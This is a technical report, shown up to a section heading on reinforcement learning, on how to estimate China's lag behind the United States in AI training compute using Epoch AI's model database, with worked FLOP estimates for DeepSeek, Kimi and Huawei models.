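# Dating China's training-compute lag from databases of AI models

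## Training compute, the model databases and what a lag in months means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Models trained with more compute have generally performed better, and outsiders can often estimate it even when a company publishes little else, so researchers use it to compare companies and countries. Most of these comparisons start from one public database, maintained by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Analysts who compare China with the United States usually express the result as a lag. A lag of 12 months means that the largest Chinese training runs now use as much compute as the largest American ones did a year ago.

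### Operations, parameters and chips

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 1e25 FLOP means 10 to the power 25 operations. Some charts, such as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025), use petaFLOP. One petaFLOP is 1e15 operations, so a training run of 1e25 FLOP appears there as 10 billion petaFLOP.

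Training compute depends mainly on how many parameters a model has and how many tokens it is trained on. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words or parts of words that the model learns from. Epoch AI's documentation uses Llama 2-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, as its standard example. It has 70 billion parameters, and training it on 2 trillion tokens took about 8e23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5e26 FLOP, some 600 times as much.

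Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, the developer tunes the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, of which post-training took 5,000, or less than 0.2%. For V4, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, used reinforcement learning on each, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. A compute count that leaves out post-training is therefore almost complete for V3 but may miss a good deal for models like V4.

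Total parameter counts are a misleading guide to the training compute of both DeepSeek models, because both use a mixture-of-experts design. In a dense model, such as Llama 2-70B, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters that a token passes through are called active parameters, and only these count toward compute. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion. Compute grows roughly in line with active parameters times tokens, so pre-training V4-Pro took about three times as many operations as pre-training V3. Using total parameters instead would put the ratio at more than five.

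A training run can also be described in terms of its hardware. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations a second, and its successor, the A100, about 312 trillion. No real run sustains the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, which is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation* page. Epoch assumes 40% in its notes on Llama 2-70B. At that rate, training the model took 1.72 million chip-hours, or about 196 years on a single A100, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once.

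### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Their first big result was a paper by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. They found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. An earlier OpenAI analysis of only 15 systems had put the doubling time at 3.4 months. The 2022 paper led the volunteers to found the institute, and the paper's dataset became the present database.

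When Epoch AI opened a public hub for its data, the collection held a little over 800 notable models, meaning ones that meet a standard of importance such as heavy citation or wide use. Epoch AI now tracks more than 3,700 models, notable or otherwise, dating back to 1950. It runs an automated search for new releases each week, staff add others by hand, and it aims to enter major models within two weeks of release.

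Epoch AI's database has a training-compute figure for only 1,429 of the 3,731 models in the documentation's latest count, or 38%. It has parameter counts for 2,377. Several of the companies with the biggest training runs are among those that publish least, so the gaps matter more than they would if they were random.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes its figures on notable models from Epoch's database as of 12 February 2026, and counts 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. Its chart of training compute shows American models well ahead, but the report warns that the comparison "cannot be fully substantiated" for recent years because American developers have not reported their training compute. The uncertainty in an estimate of China's lag therefore often comes from the American figures. Compute can be estimated from the parameter and token counts that DeepSeek publishes,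 but for the leading American models it has to be inferred from other evidence.

Our World in Data also builds its chart on Epoch AI's numbers, and Epoch lists the British government among those that cite its research. This use shows that others trust Epoch's work. But if the AI Index and Our World in Data show the same gap between two countries, the match is not independent confirmation, because both rely on the same estimates.

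### The Chinese developers and the chip controls

A handful of companies account for most of China's large training runs. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, releases its models with long technical papers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao. Moonshot, a start-up, makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM series. In the Stanford HAI count for 2025, Alibaba has 11 notable models, DeepSeek has four, and ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai have three each, compared with 19 for OpenAI.

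Huawei belongs on the list for a different reason. It is China's leading designer of AI chips (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*), and its Ascend line is the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's products.

That alternative matters because of American export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by making cut-down chips for Chinese buyers, including the H800, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. A second rule blocked sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. The US has since revised the limits several times, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them.

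The controls limit sales of both chips and chipmaking equipment. Epoch AI found in an essay on Chinese hardware that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia chips, so the limits on chip sales affect them directly. The limits on equipment make it more expensive for China to produce substitutes at the scale that the largest training runs need.

### From a ratio to a number of months

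Suppose the leader's largest training run in January 2024 uses 1e25 FLOP, and the size of its largest run grows fivefold a year. By January 2025 its largest run uses 5e25 FLOP. If the follower's largest run is then 1e25 FLOP, one fifth as big, the follower is 12 months behind, because the leader reached that size in January 2024. A follower whose largest run was one twenty-fifth the size of the leader's would be 24 months behind, and one whose largest run was half the size would be about five months behind.

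Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, which means doubling every 5.2 months.

The conversion depends on that growth rate. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year, which makes a fivefold gap a lag of 11 to 14 months. Older estimates give a much wider range. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months makes the lag eight months. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate trend to the largest models of 2015 to 2022 and got a doubling time of about 10 months, which makes the lag 23 months. They had only 16 models for that trend and said the apparent slowness might be noise. Refitting the leader's growth trend can therefore change the lag in months even if neither country has trained a new model.

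The toy example also measures the lag backwards, from the present to when the leader was at the follower's present size. How long the follower will take to reach the leader's present size depends on the follower's own growth.

The lag in months compares single training runs, which are only part of what a company does with its chips. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, speaking as technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said American labs have 10 to 100 times the computing resources of Chinese ones. It would be a mistake to convert that ratio into a lag of 17 to 34 months, because Lin was talking about all of a lab's computing resources, and labs use much of their compute for experiments and for serving customers. When Z.ai and another Chinese start-up, MiniMax, went public in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on research compute,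 and Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of it at both companies. A developer with far fewer chips can narrow the gap in its largest run by using a bigger share of them for that run, which leaves fewer for experiments.

Most of the months-behind figures in the press measure a capability lag, the time by which Chinese models trail American ones in test results, rather than a lag in training compute. Epoch AI puts the capability lag at an average of seven months since 2023, with a low of four and a high of 14. In *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek places its own best model roughly three to six months behind the leaders on reasoning tests. The headline figure of up to nine months in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also refers to the models and not to the size of their training runs. The capability lag can be shorter or longer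 than the compute lag, since a developer with better methods gets more out of each operation. Quoting one lag as if it were the other is probably the most common error in this area.

### Who wants the number

The most obvious use of compute comparisons is to evaluate export controls. If the controls are meant to keep Chinese developers from training models as large as American ones, the relative size of training runs is a fairly direct test of whether they work. Benchmark scores are a less direct test because they also reflect clever engineering.

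Lawmakers can also use the lag figure, because some AI rules apply only above a fixed amount of training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 1e25 FLOP. More models pass a fixed threshold each year as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would be above 1e26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator can use the lag to guess how long Chinese models will take to reach a given threshold after American models do.

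In 2024 Epoch AI recommended a baseline forecast in which training compute grows by a factor of four to five a year, before accounting for bottlenecks. Chip supply is one such bottleneck, and it constrains Chinese developers more than others, so a forecast for China needs its own growth rate.

The newest use of lag estimates is in the argument over whether American companies could slow down without losing their lead. A pause seems feasible if China's lag is long, but not if it is short. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object that today's gap is a poor guide to how large the gap would be if the Americans did slow down. To work that out, they divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States, including through smuggled chips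 and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

This is a good objection, and it partly applies to compute figures. The databases list a training run on smuggled chips at its full size, just as they would a run on Huawei chips, so the compute lag doesn't distinguish between the two. Distillation adds little to the recorded compute, because the student model benefits from the teacher's training but its entry includes only the operations used to train the student. If Chinese developers lost access to American models, their capability lag could grow by months while the compute lag stayed the same.

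## Which models to count and how to date them

An analyst first has to decide which models to compare and when each one appeared. The lag depends on the largest training runs in each country, so leaving out a large Chinese model makes the lag look longer, and leaving out a large American one can make it look shorter. A single choice about a country label can change the estimate by half a year.

### Notable, frontier, large-scale or everything

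Epoch AI sorts its database into overlapping groups. Anyone can use all of it or only the 1,128 models staff have flagged as notable. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) also defines two groups by training compute. Frontier models were in the top 10 when they came out, and large-scale models took at least 1e23 FLOP to train.

A model is notable if it passes any one of the tests on Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page. It can qualify by having more than 5,000 citations or more than a million monthly users. It can also qualify by advancing the state of the art, usually on a recognised benchmark, or by having similar historical importance. The cost test requires a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater. Staff can add other models at their discretion. Epoch AI's landing page for the database still gives the citation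 threshold as 1,000, so people who copy the definition from there describe a looser test than the documentation does.

The cost test gets stricter as the leading developers spend more. Malik (2026) audited the database files for a student paper, *CPSC 573 Final Project*, and found that the highest recorded training cost was about $388 million. One percent of that is $3.9 million, so the $1 million minimum no longer has any effect. A Chinese model that cost $3 million to train would now fail the test.

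When Epoch AI studied Chinese training compute in January 2025, it dropped the notability requirement because Chinese models had been less likely to qualify. This was the right decision, since a filter that removes more Chinese models than American ones makes China look further behind than it is. The bias is probably small for the most expensive training runs, which qualify as notable on cost alone, but it grows when the comparison covers the ten largest models in each country.

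The frontier group has a similar problem, because few Chinese models make a worldwide top 10. Epoch AI instead used separate running top 10s for China and the rest of the world, which left 49 Chinese and 60 other language and multimodal models. Comparing only the largest model on each side would be closer to what most people mean by a lag, but it leaves very few data points. When reusing Epoch AI's ready-made frontier label, it also helps to check the definition, because the *Records* page still describes a top five, as another data page did in January 2025. The *Changelog* lists a clarification of the criterion in May 2025.

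A fixed compute threshold avoids some of this, since whether a model counts doesn't depend on what other companies trained. Epoch AI lists 33 models estimated at 1e25 FLOP or more. Four are Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two GLM-4 models from Z.ai. Epoch AI named another 22 models that it believes fall below the threshold but cannot rule out. If a borderline Chinese model turned out to be above the threshold, China could have crossed it earlier, which would shorten the lag.

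The lag also depends on which types of model are counted. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that the first two models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. Language models didn't reach that level of compute until 2020. A Chinese language model trained with 1e23 FLOP in 2021 would therefore be four years behind if the AlphaGo systems are counted and about one year behind if they aren't. Epoch AI left both systems out of its China study as outliers. The shorter lag is more useful, because a few unusual Go programs are weak evidence of when American companies could train large language models.

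### Which models are Chinese

Epoch AI's China study counts a model as Chinese if at least one of its developers is headquartered in the People's Republic of China. Every other model goes into the comparison group. A joint project between a Beijing company and an American university therefore counts only as Chinese. This rule can raise the Chinese top 10 but not the comparison group's, so it can only shorten the lag.

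The rule does not depend on where the chips are, so a model that ByteDance trained in a rented data centre in Malaysia would still count as Chinese. That is sensible for measuring what Chinese companies can build, but less helpful for estimating how large a run China's domestic chip stock can support, because training abroad would make the lag look shorter than it is for runs inside China. Headquarters can also move. If a start-up moved from Beijing to Singapore, its later models would no longer count as Chinese, even if the same people trained them.

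Epoch AI compares China with the rest of the world, while most readers have the United States in mind. Adding countries to the leading group can lengthen the lag but not shorten it, because the group's largest training run can only grow or stay the same. In practice, the other countries have little effect on the comparison. Epoch AI lists the largest European model, Mistral Large 2, at 2.1e25 FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6e26.

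Google DeepMind's country label varies between sources. Rahman and colleagues treated DeepMind as British until it merged with Google's AI team in April 2023, and labelled its models multinational after that. Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind as both American and British in the data behind its comparison of American and Chinese capabilities, but as American only in a later table. Filtering for records listed only as American would therefore remove Google's Gemini models from the earlier table but keep them in the later one.

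In April 2024, the two largest models in Rahman and colleagues' dataset were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1e25 and 5.0e25 FLOP to train. Excluding Gemini Ultra lowers the compute of the largest American training run on record at that date by a factor of 2.4. If compute grows fivefold a year, that shortens a lag calculated from the ratio of American to Chinese compute by six or seven months.

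In the raw files, Malik counted 538 models with the country label "China", 67 with "China,China" and 40 with "China,China,China", apparently one label for each developer. A search for rows that read exactly "China" would miss the last two groups, which total 107 models. Some joint Chinese models are fairly large, such as GLM-4.5, which Z.ai built with Tsinghua University, so missing them can lengthen the estimated lag. The files also list 20 models under Hong Kong rather than China.

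### Release, announcement or end of training

The date field in Epoch AI's database can hold a publication, announcement or release date. If staff know only the year, they enter 1 July, which can be six months off. This mostly affects obscure models, but the dates of famous ones can be ambiguous too. OpenAI's o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a version release date of 16 April 2025, almost four months later. For Grok 3, the two dates are 17 February and 9 April 2025.

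Chinese models can also be dated by either announcement or release. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) gave 27 July as the date when outsiders would be able to download it. An eleven-day difference doesn't matter much when the lag is a year or more, but a four-month difference does.

The best date for measuring a compute lag would be the end of training, when the developer has finished using the compute, but developers rarely disclose it. When Epoch AI compared research spending at MiniMax and Z.ai with the training costs of their models, it matched each quarter's spending to models released one quarter later, because developers use the compute months before release.

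Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a rare case where some dates are available for estimating the delay between the end of training and release. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, according to the model's system card, staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026. Anthropic launched the model on 7 April. Training probably ended before staff got access, so the delay was likely at least six weeks, although the February version may not have been the final one.

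Suppose an American company finishes training a model in January and releases it in April. A Chinese company finishes one of the same size in October and releases it immediately. The lag is six months by release date and nine months by end of training. If the Chinese company had waited three months and the American company had not, release dates would have overstated the lag instead.

American companies may wait longer than Chinese ones to release finished models. According to scaling01, they test their models for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to the measured gap. In July 2026 the same writer argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back finished models, including GPT-6, because of legal uncertainty. This was a guess, but if it was right, lags based on release dates were too short at the time. Models that nobody announces also never enter the database.

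Developers can also announce a model before they finish training it. Epoch AI's list included Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, at 5.2e25 FLOP, while Meta was still training it. Dating the model by its announcement credits Meta with compute it had not yet used.

### Versions and fine-tunes

A developer can release many models from one pre-training run, and they look like separate runs in the database. Epoch AI's compute field gives the total compute for pre-training and fine-tuning. The figure for a fine-tuned model, which is an existing model trained further, therefore includes all the compute used to train the original model.

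DeepSeek's V3 run is the clearest example of double counting. Epoch AI's tables contain V3, an updated V3 from March 2025, V3.1, V3.2 and two versions of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. All six build on the V3 run, with compute figures between 3.3e24 and 4.2e24 FLOP. Z.ai's GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 are all listed at 4.4e24 FLOP. An analyst who treated these nine entries as independent runs would conclude that Chinese training compute barely grew during 2025. American companies also release frequent updates, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 have no compute figure, so they are left out of the American trend and don't flatten it. Double counting therefore tends to lengthen the estimated lag when the analyst fits a trend, but it makes no difference when the analyst looks only at the largest run.

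The opposite error occurs when a Chinese company fine-tunes an American model, as DeepSeek did when it trained Meta's Llama 70B on R1's outputs and released the result. The table gives no compute for that model, but almost all of the total would be compute that Meta used. A Chinese fine-tune of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would be counted as a Chinese model with at least 3.8e25 FLOP, more than any Chinese model on Epoch AI's list of the largest runs.

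Epoch AI prefers the version of a model family that used the most compute, although it gives other versions their own entries if they are notable. Its China study excluded separately fine-tuned versions of other models, such as Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's PaLM. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP doesn't count variants of Llama 3.1-405B separately. People who download the data have to make these exclusions themselves, and the field that names a model's base is filled in for only 709 records. They also need to check for duplicates. Malik removed 15 from the main file, and Epoch AI's capability tables have separate rows for the same model at different reasoning settings.

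Some cases, such as DeepSeek's V3.2, call for judgement. V3.2 is more than a renamed copy of V3, since its compute figure is about a quarter higher, but most of that compute dates from 2024. Counting it as a new run of 4.2e24 FLOP in December 2025 would be a poor measure of what DeepSeek could train at that point.

### Missing models and missing numbers

Epoch AI acknowledges that it may cover Chinese models less well than others, because they are harder to find through Chinese-language documents and websites. Rahman and colleagues tried to fix this in 2024. They translated terms such as "large AI model" into Chinese, searched for them on Baidu, China's main search engine, and noted every model in the first 100 results. They also checked SuperCLUE and OpenCompass, two leaderboards that rank models on Chinese-language tests. The Baidu searches turned up many large models they had not known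 about, which suggests that earlier counts had missed quite a lot.

Missing Chinese models make the lag look longer, but probably not by much today. Epoch AI believes that the gaps are limited among the largest models, and companies with a record-breaking model usually want people to know about it. Delays in adding models are a more persistent problem. Epoch AI enters major models quickly, but lesser-known ones can take months. A fresh download is therefore least complete for the latest months, which analysts need to estimate the current lag.

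The database also includes models without a compute figure, and their share is growing. In March 2026 Malik found compute figures for 1,379 of 3,237 models, or 43%. The share has since fallen to 38%, because the database has grown by 494 models while the number with a compute figure has risen by only 50.

Compute figures are even scarcer for recent language models. Epoch AI's capability table, which runs to June 2026, gives none for 18 American models from that year, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gives figures for two of 13 Chinese models from the same months, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7e24 FLOP) and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (5.8e24 FLOP). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on disclosure, found that training compute is among the topics they disclose least about.

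Analysts commonly drop every model that has no compute figure, but this affects the American and Chinese sides differently. The largest American figure in the table is for Grok 4, from July 2025. Dividing it by the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, compares a Chinese model with an American one nine months older, so the ratio is probably too small. Missing American figures matter less if the analyst looks for the first American model trained with as much compute as V4-Pro, because GPT-4 had already used more in March 2023 and the American records from that period are much better. A missing figure for a large Chinese model lengthens the estimated lag under either method, and both Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 lack one.

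### Other counts from the same records

Stanford HAI's AI Index assigns a model to a country if at least one author of the paper works at an institution there, so a model with authors at American and Chinese institutions adds one to each country's count. Epoch AI's China study would count the same model only as Chinese.

The AI Index also shows how much late additions can change a national count. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's notable models had doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025, but the two figures came from different downloads of the data. The 15 came from the previous year's edition, which had counted 40 American models for 2024, according to a summary by Fudan University. According to the new edition, releases fell in every major region in 2025, so China's 2024 total in the newer data must be above 30, at least twice the original count. Stanford HAI warns that Epoch AI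 keeps adding older models, and changes to the notability tests may account for some of the increase in the 2024 count.

Some charts show each country's share of compute instead of a lag. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training compute of notable models for each year and divides it among the United States, China and everyone else. It includes only models with a compute figure, and it splits the compute of a multi-country model equally among its countries, which avoids double counting. The United States and China account for nearly all the compute.

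Such a chart can mislead readers about who is catching up, because it depends on how many models each country released as well as on how large they were. Several versions of one model can therefore inflate a country's share. Missing figures matter even more. If American companies publish nothing and Epoch AI can't estimate their models' training compute, China's share for 2026 will rise even if the real gap is growing. Poleg cautions that the chart describes the selected database rather than all national AI investment, and that figures for the current year can change.

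## Estimating compute when a Chinese developer publishes the details

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Huawei have published enough about several of their models for an analyst to estimate the training compute. The analyst can multiply the model's parameter count by the number of training tokens, or multiply the number of chips by how long and how fast they ran. The first method is usually better, and for pre-training it should come within 10 or 20% of the true figure if the developer reported its numbers honestly. But using the wrong parameter count can inflate the estimate more than thirtyfold.

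### Counting operations

The first method relies on one formula:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes four more. At each layer, the chips calculate both how the error depends on the layer's inputs and how it depends on the layer's parameters, and each calculation takes two operations per parameter. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists the same three calculations as matrix multiplications for each linear layer, one forward and two backward.

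Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, as chipmakers do when they state peak speeds, but some papers count it as one and so publish totals half as large. The token count should include repeats, so a model trained twice on the same trillion tokens has two trillion training tokens.

For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3e24 FLOP.

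### Counting chip-hours

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training V3, or about 54 days on its 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for 16-bit numbers. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on matrix multiplication, gives that speed as 989 trillion operations a second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 9.5e24 operations in that time. At the typical utilisation of 30 to 50%, the estimate is 2.8e24 to 4.7e24 FLOP.

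Counting operations gives 3.3e24 FLOP, which is inside that range and implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak. But DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's matrix multiplications, and an H800 can process those up to twice as fast, so utilisation was only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. An analyst who had only the chip-hours and applied the usual 40% to the 8-bit peak would have estimated 7.6e24 FLOP, more than twice the right answer.

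Epoch AI prefers to count operations because hardware estimates usually need an assumption about utilisation, which can be far off. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports a utilisation of over 50% for a dense model trained on 8,192 of the company's Ascend chips. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30% for a mixture-of-experts model trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. An analyst who assumed 50% for the second model would overestimate its compute by two thirds.

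The match between the two methods for V3 is most useful as a check on the token count. Anyone can count V3's parameters, because DeepSeek released the model, but outsiders can't directly verify how much text it was trained on. At normal utilisation, DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are enough for 13 to 21 trillion tokens, so a claim of 5 trillion or 50 trillion would have been inconsistent with them.

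This match is weaker evidence against deliberate deception, because DeepSeek supplied both figures. A company that reported half its true tokens and half its true chip-hours would produce the same match. But understating only the chip-hours wouldn't change the operation count. If DeepSeek had used twice as many chip-hours as it reported, V3 would still have taken 3.3e24 FLOP, and the implied utilisation would be lower. Doubts about how many chips DeepSeek owns therefore mostly don't affect estimates of V3's training compute.

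### Results for the main Chinese models

The table applies the formula to Chinese models whose developers published at least some of the inputs.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3e24 |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 135 billion | 13.2 trillion | 1.1e25 |
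| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0e24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion, then about 15 trillion | 5.9e24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5e24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7e24 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | unknown | 6.3e23 per trillion tokens |

Epoch AI's figures are almost identical where it has them. It also puts Pangu Ultra at 1.1e25 FLOP, and its figures for V4-Pro and K2.5 are within 2% of those in the table. Close agreement is expected because Epoch AI uses the same formula, but it leaves little room to dispute the estimates for these models.

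Pangu Ultra used more compute than V4-Pro even though V4-Pro has 12 times as many total parameters. Pangu Ultra is dense, so all 135 billion of its parameters count toward its training compute. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B is also dense, and Epoch AI lists it at 7.9e24 FLOP, more than twice the figure for V3 or K2. Ranking Chinese models by size is therefore almost useless for comparing their training compute.

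Huawei's run is also the best evidence that a Chinese company could pass 1e25 FLOP on domestic chips. The Ascend 910A has a peak speed of 256 trillion operations a second, according to *SGEMM-cube*. At 50% utilisation, 8,192 of them would take about four months to train Pangu Ultra, which is long but not implausible. Newer Ascend chips would take less time. Pangu Ultra is the best documented of the four Chinese models on Epoch AI's list of runs above 1e25 FLOP. Much less is public about Doubao-pro and GLM-4-Plus.

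The two compute figures in use for V4-Pro are based on different token counts from the same report. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V4* gives "more than 32T" tokens, which works out to 9.4e24 FLOP. Later in the report, DeepSeek states that it trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7e24 FLOP.

Either way, the formula puts V4-Pro about 3% below the AI Act's threshold of 1e25 FLOP, but it leaves out more compute than that. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro with an extra block that predicts one more token ahead, which the count of active parameters probably excludes. The model has 61 layers, so one more block adds nearly 2%. Attention and reinforcement learning add more, so the total was probably above 1e25. For dating China's lag by threshold crossings, V4-Pro is better treated as a borderline case than as a miss.

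A compute estimate for K2.5 should include the training of its base model, K2. In the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), Moonshot explains that it built K2.5 by training K2 further on text and images together. A later version of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives about 15 trillion tokens for K2.5. Putting only those tokens into the formula yields 2.9e24 FLOP, about half the correct total, because Moonshot had already trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens.

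### Kimi K3 and the missing token count

Kimi K3 is the largest of these models and has the most important gap, its token count. Moonshot's announcement on its product site, Kimi (2026), doesn't give the count, and neither do two detailed accounts of the technical report that followed, *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The published figure for active parameters is 104.2 billion, so each trillion tokens of pre-training took about 6.3e23 FLOP.

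If Moonshot trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, as it did K2, the training took 9.7e24 FLOP, the same as V4-Pro. If it used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, the training took 2.1e25 FLOP, about as much as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. K3 needed only 16 trillion tokens to pass 1e25 FLOP. K3 has three times as many active parameters as K2, and it would be odd for Moonshot to train it on no more text, so it very likely passed that threshold, though the upper end of the range is harder to estimate.

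Moonshot also claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning that K3 gains more capability from each training operation. Higher efficiency can shorten a capability lag, but it doesn't add to the number of operations, so analysts shouldn't multiply K3's compute by 2.5.

Even less information is available about the latest flagships from Z.ai and Alibaba, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a rival open model, compares that model with a group that includes GLM-5.2 and puts the larger models in the group at 40 to 55 billion active parameters. If GLM-5.2 is in that range, it would have needed 30 to 42 trillion tokens to reach 1e25 FLOP.

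### Total parameters in place of active ones

Using total parameters is the worst mistake an analyst can make with this formula. It gives 6.0e25 FLOP for V3, 18 times too much, and 3.2e26 for V4-Pro, 33 times too much. Because the inflated V4-Pro figure is close to Epoch AI's 5e26 for Grok 4, an analyst could conclude that China had nearly caught up, when the correct figure is about one fiftieth of Grok 4's.

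The number of active parameters is easy to look up when the developer states it, as on Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, but people often have to guess it before a model's technical details come out. K3 sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts. If the same fraction of its 2.8 trillion parameters were active, that would be 50 billion. A commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* allowed for parameters outside the experts and guessed about 65 billion, or perhaps 6 billion more. The actual figure was 104 billion, so a compute estimate based on the 65 billion guess would have been almost 40% too low.

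The guess failed mainly because K3 also has two shared experts that process every token, and they turned out to be very big. Each routed expert works on a compressed version of the token, half as wide as the one the shared experts use. A ratio of selected experts to all experts leaves out the shared experts and the attention layers, which also process every token.

Some models don't have a single active parameter count. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists the activated parameters of DeepSeek's newer small model as "8B/16B". An analyst has to find out which tokens activate 8B parameters and which activate 16B, or accept a compute estimate that could be off by a factor of two.

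### Long contexts

The formula counts computation that uses the model's parameters, but it leaves out attention, the process in which a language model compares each token with the tokens before it. The amount of comparison grows with the context, the length of text that the model handles at once. Leaving out attention matters little for short texts, but it can take up most of the compute for very long ones.

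Moonshot's K2 runs attention in 64 parallel units called heads, half as many as V3. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), doubling the number of heads would have raised the operations for each generated token by 83% at a context of 128,000 tokens. Attention must therefore already account for roughly 83% of the operations at that length, so the formula would capture only about a sixth of the total.

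Developers do most pre-training on much shorter sequences. The compute for attention per token is proportional to the length of the context, so at 4,000 tokens it would add about 15% to the formula's result for K2. The average over a 4,000-token training sequence is about half that, because tokens near the start have little text before them. Huawei used sequences of 4,000 tokens for the first 12 trillion of Pangu Ultra's 13.2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek also started V4-Pro at 4,000 and then increased the length in steps to a million.

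DeepSeek extended V3's context window in a separate stage after pre-training, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. This took 119,000 chip-hours, or about 4% of the total. If the chips ran at the same utilization as in pre-training, this stage added 1.5e23 FLOP and brought V3 to about 3.4e24 FLOP.

Newer designs need less compute for long contexts. V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as V3.2 at a context of a million tokens, even though it has more active parameters. About three quarters of K3's attention layers use a fixed amount of compute per token, however long the text is. The formula should therefore leave out less compute at any given length for these models, although both developers now train on longer contexts than any used for V3. A correction for attention is worth making when a model is close to a threshold, but it rarely matters otherwise.

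### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

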